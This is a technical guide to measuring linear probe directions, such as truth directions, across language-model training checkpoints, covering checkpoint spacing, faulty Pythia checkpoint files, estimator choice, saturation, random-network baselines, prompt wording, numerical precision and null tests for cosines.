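Evenly spaced checkpoints are a fixed number of steps apart, while logarithmically spaced checkpoints each come at r times the step of the last, so the interval grows in proportion to the training so far. Logarithmic spacing suits training because networks change quickly at first and slowly later. Covering steps 100 to 143,000 with r = 1.1 takes about 77 checkpoints and locates any onset to within 10%.

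Pythia mixes logarithmic and even spacing, with checkpoints at doubling steps up to 512 and then every 1,000 steps. From step 10,000, the gap between checkpoints is at most 10% of the training so far, which is fine for most purposes. But the step count doubles between the checkpoints at 1,000 and 2,000, which is about when induction heads form. The reorganisation of the readout that He and colleagues found runs from roughly step 570 to step 1,570, and only one released checkpoint falls in that range.

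An event shorter than the gap between checkpoints may not appear in any of them. If a dip lasts d steps and the checkpoints are Δ steps apart, with Δ larger than d, the chance that a checkpoint falls within the dip is d/Δ, provided the dip's timing is unrelated to the checkpoint schedule. Pythia's later checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a 300-step dip has a 30% chance of showing up, and then only as a single odd point that a researcher might well dismiss as noise. To guarantee five points within the dip, she would have to save a checkpoint every 60 steps.

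### A dip and its low point

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied a dip that was just long enough to see. They gave Pythia models sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is Mary, the name that occurs once. For each prompt they computed

LD = logit(correct name) − logit(repeated name)

and counted how often LD was positive, so that guessing would score 50%. The official 160M model started near 50%, fell to 32% at step 2,000 and later rose to nearly 100%.

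The dip did not show in the model's loss on ordinary text, which fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.96 at step 3,000. "Below chance" here means only that the model ranked the wrong name above the right one. At the low point, its top prediction was neither name on 98.7% of prompts.

Dahiya and Blondin attribute the dip to two computations that develop at different times. At step 2,000, some attention heads were already copying the repeated name towards the output. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with their average outputs on prompts with no repeated name, the mean LD rose by 0.80. To check that the heads copied a name, the researchers changed only the information the heads read from the name's first mention, and the heads' contribution changed to match the new name.

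In the finished model, another head lowers the repeated name's logit. At step 2,000, this head directed less than 1% of its attention to the name's second mention. Dahiya and Blondin put the head's final weights into the step-2,000 model and changed nothing else. The mean LD rose from −0.75 to +0.85, about 35% of the way to its final value of 3.79. This is good evidence that weak suppression contributed to the dip, though other changes must account for most of the recovery. It is still unclear why copying develops first.

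The timing is less certain. The suppressing head's attention to the second mention rose from 0.9% at step 2,000 to 85% at step 3,000. These are neighbouring checkpoints, so they can't show whether the head became active before the model started to recover, a limit Dahiya and Blondin acknowledge. In the 1B model, where the low point fell at step 1,000, their checkpoints were too sparse to show the shape of the change.

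To look more closely, they trained another 160M model for 10,000 steps on the deduplicated Pile and released it as *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* (2026). They saved a checkpoint every 10 steps up to step 100, every 50 up to step 3,000 and every 200 after that. The model's accuracy was lowest at step 2,850.

The retrained model's low point at step 2,850 is consistent with the official model's at step 2,000, because if the official model had a single dip, its true minimum could lie anywhere between steps 1,000 and 3,000. We can't use the new run to narrow that range, because the two runs are different networks. At step 1,000 the retrained model's loss differed by 0.287 from the official deduplicated model's, although from step 2,000 onwards the two stayed within 0.056 of each other. Dahiya and Blondin found the dip in all nine of the PolyPythias 160M runs they tried, so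 it isn't specific to one run, but the figure of 2,850 comes from a single seed.

A researcher who has her own run with closely spaced checkpoints can measure how much the spacing matters. She keeps only the checkpoints from every thousandth step, repeats the analysis, and sees how far the onset or the low point moves. If it moves by more than the difference she wants to explain, the public checkpoints are too far apart to answer her question.

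### The Pythia-2.8B fault

The decision rule in the previous section excluded checkpoints whose weights duplicate another step's. Pythia has such checkpoints, and the 2.8B model is the worst case. In *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, William Li (2026) traced this model through five generations of repositories on Hugging Face, which hosts the suite.

| Repository | Standard Pile | Deduplicated Pile (name ends in "-deduped" or "-deduped-v…") |
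|---|---|---|
| pythia-2.7b | No fault found | No fault found |
| pythia-2.8b-v0 | Identical to pythia-2.7b | Identical to pythia-2.7b-deduped |
| neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b | Every step holds final weights from the first two generations | The same fault |
| neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b-v1 | Every step holds the same weights | No fault found |
| pythia-2.8b | Faulty in two different ways | No fault found |

The last row is the current release. Its standard repository stores each checkpoint in more than one format. The two single-file versions, model.safetensors and pytorch_model.bin, contain the same weights at every step, and these weights are nearly identical to those of the finished deduplicated model. The sharded version, which splits the weights over several files, contains the deduplicated model's weights from the matching step.

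The error therefore depends on which file the software loads. If it loads a single-file version, every measure is flat from step 0 to step 143,000. A hasty researcher could miss this and report that the truth direction existed before training began. If it loads the sharded version, the curves look normal but come from the wrong run. Comparing hashes within the repository reveals only the first fault, because the sharded files do differ from step to step. To find the second, the researcher has to compare the sharded files with those in the deduplicated repository.

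Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, caught duplicate checkpoint files with an automatic check that required every checkpoint in a run to have a different hash. Xun also cites a March 2026 GitHub report that the files for steps 0 to 6,300 were identical.

Li wrote that EleutherAI was fixing the files, but anyone using them should assume the fault remains. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (October 2026) reports hashes for 23 Pythia revisions, and the 2.8B revisions for steps 16,000, 64,000 and 143,000 still loaded identical weights. The paper excludes them from its main analysis and reports that its repeatability check at 2.8B had measured one model twice. It doesn't say when the files were downloaded, so the downloads may predate a repair.

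The v0 repositories and the current deduplicated one are sound records of training, because each step holds its own weights. However, the deduplicated model may have been misnamed. Li resumed training from its step-0 checkpoint on both versions of the Pile and measured the distance to the published weights. Training on the standard Pile gave closer weights in every comparison, for example at a distance of 2.36, against 2.63 for the deduplicated Pile. As a control, he repeated the test with the 70M deduplicated model, and the deduplicated Pile gave closer weights, as it should. Li calls the evidence convincing but not conclusive.

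If he is right, the current release has no 2.8B model trained on deduplicated text. This would undermine a dose prediction, because a researcher who counts how often a fact occurs in the deduplicated Pile would be using the wrong dataset. It would have little effect on a prediction about the order of events within the run.

Li's control also shows how hard it is to fill gaps in a released run by training it again. He started the 70M model from the original step-0 weights, on what should be the right data and with the original software versions. By step 1,000, the cosine similarity between his weights and the published ones had fallen to 0.933. In his 2.8B runs, the number of small batches each GPU summed before an update had the largest influence, because it changes the rounding. A researcher who reruns a stretch of training to save more checkpoints should compare her last one with the released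 checkpoint for that step, because if they are far apart, her checkpoints belong to a different run.

### Quieter faults

EleutherAI trained the suite twice, and the first version, v0, is still online. In v0, the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models used batches of about four million tokens and took 71,500 steps. According to Pythia Paths, EleutherAI doubled the step labels for these models so that the same label would correspond to the same amount of text across the suite. Their "step 1,000" is therefore the 500th weight update. The labels can be used as they are to test predictions about the amount of training text, but they overstate the number of updates by a factor of two.

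The learning rate schedule also differs. According to EleutherAI, the rate fell to 10% of its starting value in v0 models up to 2.8B, but to zero in the 6.9B and 12B models, so the two largest models had almost stopped changing by the end. If a probe direction stabilizes late in training in v0-12B but keeps drifting in v0-1.4B, the schedule alone may explain the difference. In v1, the rate ends at 10% for all sizes.

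The current suite also has an irregularity at the same two sizes, 6.9B and 12B. Their configurations omitted a setting for the initial weights, so these models were initialised differently from the others. Any trend that appears only when they are included could come from this difference. The simplest check is to refit the trend without them, although this leaves a narrower range of sizes.

For the smallest models, the fault affects comparisons between seeds. Until late February 2026, the pythia-14m and pythia-31m repositories held models trained on the deduplicated Pile, while seeds 1 to 9 at those sizes were trained on the standard Pile. EleutherAI has since moved the old models to names ending in "-deduped" and put standard-Pile models in their place. But its current list, *PolyPythias*, still groups the deduplicated models with the nine seeds. Treating all ten runs as repeats of one experiment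 therefore mixes differences between seeds with a difference in training data. To avoid this, researchers can replace the deduplicated models with the current pythia-14m and pythia-31m, or use only the nine seeds.

### Checks before the first measurement

These faults take little time to find, and a researcher should look for them before she fits a probe.

1. Hash the weights. Hugging Face stores a small pointer for each large file, with its hash (of a standard type called SHA-256) and its size. EleutherAI's *pythia-2.8b* shows one for a file of 5.7 gigabytes, so comparing pointers for 154 checkpoints saves downloading almost 900 gigabytes. Equal hashes mean identical files. Different hashes don't guarantee different weights, because converting a file can change its other contents. She should therefore also hash the tensors after loading them, and compare them with those of related models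 as well as with other steps. Cosine similarity will catch near-copies that hashes miss.

2. Confirm that the loss changes between steps. She runs one fixed sample of text through every checkpoint she plans to use. Exactly equal losses suggest duplicates, and an isolated jump suggests a damaged file or an unstable run. Michaelov and colleagues traced an unusually wide confidence interval in a group of GPT-2 models to a single checkpoint of one seed, at step 256,000. A smoothly falling loss is necessary but doesn't show that the weights come from the right run, as the sharded 2.8B files demonstrate.

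3. Pin the revision. A branch name such as "main" can point to different files next month, so she records the full commit identifier, the file format and the hashes. EleutherAI's card for *pythia 70m* describes step 143,000 as the same as "main". For the deduplicated 70M model, Pythia Paths found that the two matched in the PyTorch file but had different hashes in the safetensors file. That may be a harmless conversion, but she would have to load both to know.

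4. Confirm what the step label means. She writes down the batch size, the number of weight updates and the number of tokens read at each checkpoint, along with the version of the data and the learning-rate schedule. For current Pythia models, step 20,000 means 20,000 updates and 41.9 billion tokens. For v0-160M the same label means 10,000 updates on about the same amount of text, so a prediction that names only "step 20,000" has to say which of the two it is about.

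## Measuring a probe direction at every checkpoint

Once a researcher knows that her checkpoints are sound, she can look for the truth direction in each one. She first has to decide how to compute the direction and whether to recompute it at each checkpoint. Either choice can shift the measured onset or make the direction seem to rotate when it hasn't.

### Two ways to compute a direction

The simpler estimator is the difference in class means, which the alignment prediction also used:

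v = μ_true − μ_false

The other common estimator is logistic regression, which chooses weights w and an offset b to minimise

(1/n) Σ_i log(1 + exp(−y_i(w·h_i + b))) + λ‖w‖².

Here h_i is the activation for statement i, y_i is again +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. The vector v describes how the average activation differs between true and false statements. Projecting an activation onto the vector w gives a guess at whether the statement is true or false. Haufe and colleagues drew this distinction for brain recordings in 2014, and called vectors like v patterns and vectors like w filters.

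The two vectors differ when activations are correlated. Suppose both classes have a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix Σ. With plenty of data and a weak penalty, logistic regression then gives a w proportional to Σ⁻¹v. Take activations with only two coordinates. True statements have a first coordinate that is higher by 1 on average and the same second coordinate, so v = (1, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9:

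Σ = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]], so Σ⁻¹v = (1/0.19)(1, −0.9).

The filter (1, −0.9) has a cosine of 1/√1.81 = 0.74 with the pattern (1, 0), an angle of 42°. The second coordinate contains no information about truth by itself, but it shares most of its noise with the first. Subtracting 0.9 times the second coordinate from the first leaves the gap between the classes at 1 and cuts the variance of the score from 1 to 0.19, which raises the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.95.

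A researcher who mistook this filter for a pattern would wrongly conclude that true statements lower the second coordinate. She could also see a rotation unrelated to truth. If the correlation were 0 at one checkpoint and 0.9 at the next, w would turn by 42° even if v did not change. Multiplying w by the covariance Σ recovers the pattern's direction, since Σ(1, −0.9) = (0.19, 0). But with thousands of dimensions and only a few thousand statements, her estimate of Σ will be poor, so computing v directly is safer.

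The penalty also affects the direction of w. With equal numbers of true and false statements, a very strong penalty makes w point along v, and a weak one lets it approach Σ⁻¹v. The effect of a given λ depends on the size of the activations, because doubling them all makes the same penalty four times weaker. Activations change size during training, so a fixed λ gives a different estimator at different checkpoints. To avoid this, she can rescale every coordinate to unit variance at each checkpoint before fitting. She then has to divide each weight by that coordinate's standard deviation before comparing w with any direction in the original activation space.

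Class means are the better choice for an alignment prediction, because the derivation from the loss concerned how training pushes activations. A filter, such as the direction logistic regression learns, also reflects noise that the derivation leaves out. Predictions about order or onset usually concern when information becomes readable, so logistic regression suits them. Steering experiments mostly use class means. In the two-coordinate example, an onset threshold of 0.8 would count the direction as present under one estimator and absent under the other. The plan should therefore name the estimator that will be used to judge the prediction, and the researcher can report the other beside it.

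### Refitting the probe or freezing it

A researcher can refit the probe at every checkpoint, or fit it at one checkpoint and apply it unchanged to the others. Refitting tests whether any direction separates the classes, so the probe can keep scoring 95% even if the original direction no longer does. Applying a frozen probe tests whether that original direction still separates them. If the frozen probe's score falls, the model may have lost the distinction or may now represent it along a different direction. In most cases, comparing the frozen and refitted scores is enough to tell which happened.

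| Refitted probe | Frozen probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The old direction still separates the classes, though it may have turned. |
| High | Low | The classes are still separable, but along a different direction. |
| Low | Low | No direction that the probe can find separates the classes any more. |
| Low | High | The refitted probe has overfitted or had too few statements. |

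AUROC is a safer metric than accuracy for frozen probes. If training adds the same vector c to every activation, every score changes by w·c. Accuracy may drop to 50%, but the ranking of the statements stays the same, so the AUROC does too.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, checked a frozen truth probe for this kind of drift in models fine-tuned on synthetic documents about invented companies and AI systems. They fine-tuned the chat model directly in some cases. In others, they fine-tuned the base model and added the resulting weight change to the chat model, which they call grafting. Their probe was a logistic regression on 1,600 statements about translations, numbers, cities and general facts, fitted to the chat model before the fine-tuning. When they trained the probe on three of the four topics and scored it on the fourth, the average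 AUROC was 0.947 in Qwen3-14B and 0.966 in Llama-3.3-70B. The worst single result in Qwen was 0.615, so the direction did not transfer equally well to every topic.

They then applied the frozen probe to the fine-tuned models. On plain factual statements, its AUROC in Qwen fell from 1.000 to between 0.987 and 0.993 after grafting, and to between 0.968 and 0.985 after direct fine-tuning. The probe scores 1.000 on its own training statements, so these figures were probably measured on those statements rather than new ones. Its AUROC for separating real entities from fictional and made-up ones fell much further, from 0.844 to 0.753 after grafting and to 0.649 after direct fine-tuning.

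The drift on plain statements looks too small to account for the loss on entities. But when the statements were in chat format, the directly fine-tuned models also lost more than the grafted models on ordinary facts, with average AUROC falling from 0.978 to 0.899, compared with 0.949 for the grafted models. Part of the difference between the two methods may come from movement of the truth direction. Refitting the probe on each model would show how much. These models differ from the one that supplied the probe by only a short fine-tuning run, and pre-training changes a network far more.

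In an exploratory study of how OLMo 3 7B represents harmful requests, Maruyama and Pace computed class-mean directions at 39 checkpoints across the whole training run, then froze several and scored them at all the other checkpoints. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked throughout pre-training but did worse once the model had become a chat assistant. Directions computed from about step 80,000 onward worked at nearly all later checkpoints, and those from the finished assistant worked at checkpoints as far back as about that step.

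The cosines between checkpoints show that the direction made its largest single turn after step 80,000, when fine-tuning of the base model began, so it had not settled by then. A frozen direction can still separate the classes after such a turn if they are far apart. For example, if the means are six standard deviations apart and the noise is equal in all directions, a direction that is off by 60° still has an AUROC of 0.98. So she should report the cosine between checkpoints along with the frozen score, and also the cosine between directions from two random halves of the statements at the same checkpoint. If the two halves give a cosine of only 0.8, a cosine of 0.8 between checkpoints is no evidence of movement.

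### When the score is high from the start

A measure is saturated when it is so close to its maximum that it can't show further change. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained probes on 37 early checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, one every 1,000 steps. The probes were trained to distinguish morally loaded sentences, such as "She betrayed the woman", from neutral ones, such as "She greeted the woman". Averaged over the 16 layers, accuracy rose from 59% at step 0 to 94% at step 4,000, then stayed nearly flat, reaching 95% at step 36,000.

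The likely reason is that the answer can be predicted from single words. A classifier using only word frequencies scored 86% on these sentences. Reblitz-Richardson also ran three other tasks, and those that were easier for the word-frequency classifier had earlier onsets.

| Task | Word frequencies alone | Step at which probe accuracy reached 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Moral or neutral word | 86% | 1,000 |
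| Positive or negative adjective | 80% | 2,000 |
| Moral meaning from context | 63% | 5,000 (4,000 to 7,000 for different splits of the data) |
| Grammatical or scrambled sentence | 59% | 6,000 |

A researcher testing a prediction about learning order could easily misread this table as showing that models learn sentiment before grammar. The order of the onsets is weak evidence of learning order unless a word-frequency classifier performs about equally well on both of her datasets.

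One remedy is to test the probe on kinds of sentence it has not seen. The third task used pairs of sentences with the same verb, in which a mild word changes the moral meaning. In one pair, someone lies to her parents either to protect her brother or to humiliate him. Reblitz-Richardson wrote 50 pairs for each of four constructions, in which the moral difference depended on the motive, the target, the consequence or the roles of the people involved. The probe was trained on three constructions and tested on the fourth, which shared almost none of the words that indicate the moral label with the others. On the fully trained model it scored 84.8%, against 59.8% for a word-frequency classifier. Over the early checkpoints its accuracy rose from 55% at step 0 to 67% at step 2,000, 78% at step 5,000 and about 82% at step 9,000, then stayed there. Accuracy on this harder test thus kept rising for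 about 5,000 steps after accuracy on the easy one had levelled off.

Saturation was worse in Maruyama and Pace's experiment, where the score was high from the start. They compared harmful prompts in seven categories, such as violence and privacy violation, with harmless instructions from another dataset. Near initialisation, the AUROC on new prompts from the same sources was already about 0.9. A network with random weights has learned nothing about harm, so the probe must have been using some other difference between the datasets.

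To find out what, they kept the directions fixed and changed the test prompts. First they had a language model reword the prompts. The early AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 in some categories but stayed near its maximum for violence and privacy. The rewording may have introduced a new difference between harmful and harmless prompts, because only the instructions for the harmful ones asked for matching length and punctuation.

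The more informative test used matched pairs, in which each harmless prompt kept the structure of a harmful one but had different content. On these pairs, the AUROC began near chance and rose fairly steadily during training. The high early scores returned when the harmless prompts were also paraphrased, so that sentence structure again differed between the classes, which suggests that the probe had been using structure as well as vocabulary.

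Maruyama and Pace also tried a truth direction, using statements about cities. Its AUROC rose during pre-training instead of starting near the maximum, perhaps because that dataset offers fewer superficial cues. A researcher can reduce such cues by using each city and each country equally often in true and false statements, so that no single word indicates whether a statement is true. The choice of layer also matters. They used layer 15 throughout because it had the highest AUROC in the finished assistant. If a direction first forms in another layer, measurements from a layer chosen this way will place its onset too late.

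### Measuring tolerance to noise

Reblitz-Richardson also proposed keeping the easy test and changing the measure. The idea is to add random noise to the test activations and find the smallest standard deviation σ at which the probe's accuracy falls below 60%. This is the critical noise, and a representation with a low value is fragile. For a linear probe it depends only on how far the activations lie from the boundary between the classes. If m_i is that distance for statement i, counted as negative when the probe is wrong, the expected accuracy is

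(1/n) Σ_i Φ(m_i/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If all the distances equalled m, the critical noise would be about 4m. Two probes can both score 95% while one has much more room to spare.

On the OLMo 2 checkpoints, the critical noise fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, a change that accuracy had not shown. Most of this fall came from a change in the scale of the activations. A lower critical noise can mean that the representation is more fragile, but the distances m_i also shrink when all the activations get smaller, even if their arrangement is unchanged. After Reblitz-Richardson corrected for the typical size of each layer's activations, the critical noise was 13.8 at step 4,000 and 15.0 at step 36,000.

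Reblitz-Richardson recommends the corrected measure for comparing layers and the raw measure for comparisons within a layer, on the assumption that a layer's scale is fixed. That assumption holds at a single checkpoint but not between checkpoints, so a study of training should use the corrected measure throughout.

The corrected measure did detect a difference in a fine-tuning experiment. The experiment trained three copies of an early checkpoint, one on fables, one on a scientific text, and one on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong". Probe accuracy afterwards was 74% or 75% for all three. The corrected critical noise was 1.37 for the repeated statements and 1.75 and 1.87 for the two natural texts. The difference between fables and repeated statements had a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.91. That interval barely excludes zero, and with only one model per text, it doesn't account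 for variation between seeds.

Two faults in measuring noise tolerance are easy to avoid. A probe that scores under 60% without any noise automatically gets the lowest noise level tested as its critical noise, so part of the early rise in noise tolerance only reflects the rise in accuracy. Testing only a few noise levels also gives coarse results. With five levels, correcting for scale reversed the order of the three fine-tuned models, but this artefact disappeared when Reblitz-Richardson calculated the critical noise from the distances.

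### Comparing with untrained networks

A probe can score above chance even on an untrained network, so chance is the wrong baseline. Each token starts with its own random vector, and random layers tend to keep these vectors distinct. The probe can therefore learn which words a sentence contains, which is often enough to score above chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this into a statistical test. (The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon.) The researcher runs the whole procedure on B networks with the same architecture and random weights. If k of them score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is

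p = (1 + k)/(B + 1).

The smallest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 random networks and 0.0099 with 100. Step 0 supplies only one random network, so B = 1 and the p-value can't go below 0.5. A high score at step 0 is a clear warning, but a low one doesn't establish that the trained score is unusual. A researcher can create more random networks without any training by loading the model's configuration and drawing new initial weights in the way the suite did.

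The paper applied the test to three familiar probing tasks, with 100 random networks each time.

| Property | Model | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Every layer was clearly better. | No layer was distinguishable, though later layers came closer. |
| Part of speech | BERT | Accuracy peaked in the middle layers. | Only the middle layers were better, by a much smaller margin. |
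| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160M | Even the embeddings were far better. | The last layers were clearly better. |

For the geography task, the random networks kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input) and had random weights only in the layers above. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, and a probe on the output of the random layers explained about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the gap was about 25 standard deviations of the random results. The trained layers therefore add some information, but much of what the probe finds is already in the embeddings.

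The researcher has to choose the comparison that fits her claim. Comparing with fully random networks tests whether training made any difference. Comparing with random layers over trained embeddings tests whether the trained layers contribute anything beyond the vocabulary. If she claims that a model combines "Paris" and "France" to judge a statement, she needs the second comparison. If the probe does no better on the trained network than on random ones, it can read the property about as well without training, though the property may still be present in the activations. The useful quantity to plot at each checkpoint is therefore the probe's score minus its average score on random networks.

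Another control is to shuffle the labels. Maruyama and Pace assigned the labels "safe" and "unsafe" at random 20 times, recomputed the direction each time, and scored it against the true labels. The average AUROC was 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. But the spread between runs grew considerably at later checkpoints, with some directions scoring very high and others very low. They explain that a trained network's activations are so strongly organised that a slight accidental imbalance in the shuffled labels can pick out a real division among them. One shuffled run is therefore not enough, and a noise floor measured at step 1,000 will be too low for step 100,000.

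### The wording of the prompt

The researcher also has to choose how to present her statements to the model. She might give the bare sentence, add "True or false?", or ask whether the sentence is correct. If the direction represents the concept of truth, this choice should make little difference.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested the same assumption for a direction that supposedly shows whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Noël wrote six introductions that presented a task as a test and six that presented it as ordinary use. Pairing each test introduction with each ordinary-use one, on identical tasks, gave 36 class-mean directions for each of ten models. Two directions from the same pair of introductions but different halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, so a researcher who had only split the tasks in half would have thought the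 direction almost perfectly reliable. Two directions from different pairs had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68°.

The wording also changed a conclusion about model size. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between the probe's score and the logarithm of the size was +0.94 with one introduction for ordinary use and −0.82 with another. Four points can produce almost any correlation, and Noël calculates that if both signs were equally likely, the observed pattern of sign changes would arise by chance 83% of the time. The stronger evidence that the wordings consistently disagreed is that each gave much the same slope on separate halves of the test items, with an estimated reliability of 0.87 for the full set.

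More test items would not have helped. Noël estimated what share of the variation in measured scores reflects stable differences between the models, excluding effects common to all of them. The share was 0.018 for a single wording, and would rise to 0.021 with unlimited items and to 0.54 with unlimited wordings. These figures come from four models and a deliberately varied set of introductions, so they won't carry over to truth directions at different checkpoints. Using several wordings is still the remedy, so the researcher should write them in advance, compute a curve for each, and say in her plan how many must show the predicted onset.

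The researcher should also record details that papers tend to omit. Noël scored 12 versions of the procedure, all consistent with the published descriptions. They differed in details such as which layers counted, whether the average included blank tokens, and how the prompt file marked the end of a line. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other factor and over ten times as much as the model. A checkpoint study should at least use identical code for every step.

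When a suite continues into fine-tuning, a researcher who uses plain text for the base checkpoints and chat format for the later ones may attribute to fine-tuning a drop in the probe's AUROC that came from the format. In one of the Qwen models that Nutter and colleagues fine-tuned directly, the frozen truth probe had an AUROC of 0.968 on plain statements and 0.835 on the same kinds of statement in chat format. Using plain text at every checkpoint avoids the problem.

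### Numerical precision

Numerical precision is a smaller worry. Computers round their results, and on a graphics processor the rounding can depend on how many inputs it processes at once. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured the effect on 768 probes in three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, using batches of 4, 8 and 16 inputs and the number formats fp32 (32 bits), fp16 and bf16 (both 16 bits).

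In bf16, changing the batch size moved a typical activation by about 1% of its length, and in fp16 by about an eighth as much. But at the last token of the prompt, probe accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points in 1,392 comparisons, and only 0.076% of individual classifications changed.

Activations from text that the model generates are less stable, because a rounding difference can change one word and then everything after it. In bf16, changing the batch size changed the output within the first twenty generated tokens in a quarter of cases. Where the generated tokens differed, 12.9% of classifications changed, compared with at most 0.15% where the tokens matched. A checkpoint study should therefore use activations from fixed text wherever it can.

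The exception was Gemma-3-4B in fp16, which can't store numbers above 65,504. The model's activations exceeded that limit, and every value recorded from the middle layer upwards was invalid. If software silently replaced the invalid values with zeros, the result would be an ordinary-looking score of 50%. Activations can be much larger at some checkpoints than at others, so the researcher should check for invalid values at every step.

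A researcher can measure the remaining effect of batch size in her own set-up by running the checkpoints around an onset twice, with a different batch size each time. If the onset moves to a different checkpoint, the score there was too close to the threshold to date the onset.

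## Testing whether a direction follows a training quantity

The researcher now has a truth direction for every checkpoint, with a score for how well it separates true statements from false ones. Her mechanism may imply that the direction follows another training quantity, such as the gradient or the number of relevant facts in the data. Some of these quantities are single numbers at each checkpoint, so she can plot them over training and compare the curve with that of the score. Others are vectors in the same space as the activations, so she can measure the angle between them and the direction.

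| Training quantity | What she compares |
|---|---|
| Loss | The direction's score with the loss on the tokens it should help to predict |
| Gradient with respect to activations | The direction with the difference between the average gradients on true and false statements |
| Change in activations | The direction with the way activations move between two checkpoints |
| Curvature | The direction's onset with changes in how sharply the loss bends |
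| Concept frequency | The direction's strength with how often the relevant facts have occurred in the text so far |

### Two curves that both rise

Suppose a researcher measures the cosine between her truth direction and its predicted target at six evenly spaced checkpoints. She also counts how many statements about capital cities the model has been trained on by each checkpoint. The numbers in this example are invented.

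| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Statements read (thousands) | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 6.0 |

The correlation of 0.996 between the two rows is weaker support for a dose prediction than it looks. A running total can only go up, and anything else that grows steadily, such as the electricity the run has used, would correlate with the cosine almost as well. A significance test that shuffles the checkpoints doesn't help. Only one of the 720 possible orderings gives a correlation this high, but that just reflects the fact that both rows increase throughout, which was already clear.

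Differencing compares the changes between neighbouring checkpoints instead of the values themselves. The cosine grew by 0.10, 0.08, 0.11, 0.08 and 0.11, and the count by 0.9, 1.2, 0.9, 1.2 and 0.8. The correlation between these changes is −0.97, so, contrary to her prediction, the cosine grew less in the intervals when training included more statements about capitals.

She should not report this as a refutation either, because five changes are too few to establish much. Eight of the 120 ways of reordering them give a correlation of −0.97 (some values are tied), and none gives a lower one. The p-value is therefore 8/120, or 0.067, and no ordering of these values could have reached the 5% level. The standard t-test for a correlation gives 0.006 on the same data, but it assumes that the changes are independent and normally distributed, which she can't check with only five. The changes may also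 be mostly noise. A straight line from 0.10 to 0.58 passes within 0.014 of all six cosines, so a measurement error of that size would account for all the variation she is trying to explain.

Differencing removes a steady trend that two measures share, but not a shared curve. If both measures rise quickly at first and then level off, as many do in training, their changes will both shrink and so will still correlate. Differencing also amplifies noise, because an error that makes one value too high makes the change before it too large and the change after it too small. If the proposed mechanism implies a delay between the data and the direction, the researcher has to fix the delay in advance, because trying ten delays amounts to running ten tests.

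With several seeds, a researcher can permute whole runs. She pairs the direction's curve from one seed with the gradient's curve from another, and checks whether curves from the same seed match better than these mismatched pairs. The typical course of training is the same in every pair, so whatever its shape, it can't make the same-seed pairs match better. Three runs allow only six pairings, so the p-value can't go below 0.17, while with five runs the minimum is 0.008. This test only works for quantities that differ between runs. Runs trained on the same text in a different order have seen nearly the same number of statements about capitals by any given step, so permuting them gives almost no evidence about whether the direction follows frequency.

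The remaining option is to compare many cases at one fixed step. She could take step 20,000 and ask whether truth is easier to read for topics that have appeared more often in the training data so far. Because every topic is measured at the same step, a trend over training can't contribute to the result, though other differences between the topics still can.

Pooling data from different runs can create a false correlation, just as a trend can. For example, if a higher learning rate makes two measures larger, pooled runs with different learning rates will show a correlation even if the measures are unrelated within each run. Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) avoided this in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, where they compared several measures of how weights move. They trained 30 combinations of image model and optimizer, computed each correlation within a single combination,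 and reported the median.

### How large a cosine has to be

The average squared cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is 1/d, because the squared components of a unit vector add up to 1 and each component's square has the same average. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore 1/√d, which is 0.036 for d = 768. A cosine of 0.3 is more than eight standard deviations from zero.

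The standard is too lenient, because real activations do not fill their space evenly. If 768-dimensional activations vary equally along 20 directions and hardly at all along the rest, two directions drawn from them have a typical cosine of 1/√20, or 0.22. More generally, let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations, u the target, and z a random direction drawn with covariance Σ. Then, approximately,

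average of cos²(u, z) = uᵀΣu / (‖u‖² tr Σ),

where tr Σ is the total variance. The right-hand side is the share of the variance that lies along u. If that share is 9%, the typical cosine is 0.3, and the researcher's impressive result is what an arbitrary direction in these activations would give. A target along which the activations barely vary has the opposite problem, and even a cosine of 0.03 may be unusual.

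A researcher can draw random directions with the right covariance without estimating the covariance matrix Σ. She shuffles the labels "true" and "false" among her statements, recomputes the difference in class means, and takes its cosine with the target direction. A thousand shuffles give her a null distribution from the same estimator and activations. The variance of the activations includes the gap between true and false statements, which makes the test slightly too strict. If the gap is large, she can subtract each class's mean from its activations before shuffling.

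Four details affect the result:

- If the target also depends on the labels, as a difference between average gradients does, she should recompute both vectors from each shuffle. Otherwise an accidental imbalance, such as longer sentences among the true statements, can align the two real vectors but not the shuffled ones.
- If she uses logistic regression, she has to refit it on every shuffle. A filter tends towards directions in which the activations vary least, so shuffled filters scatter quite differently from shuffled class means.
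- If she reports the best of 24 layers, each shuffle has to report its best layer too.
- She needs a new null at every checkpoint, because the covariance changes during training, as the shuffled labels of Maruyama and Pace showed.

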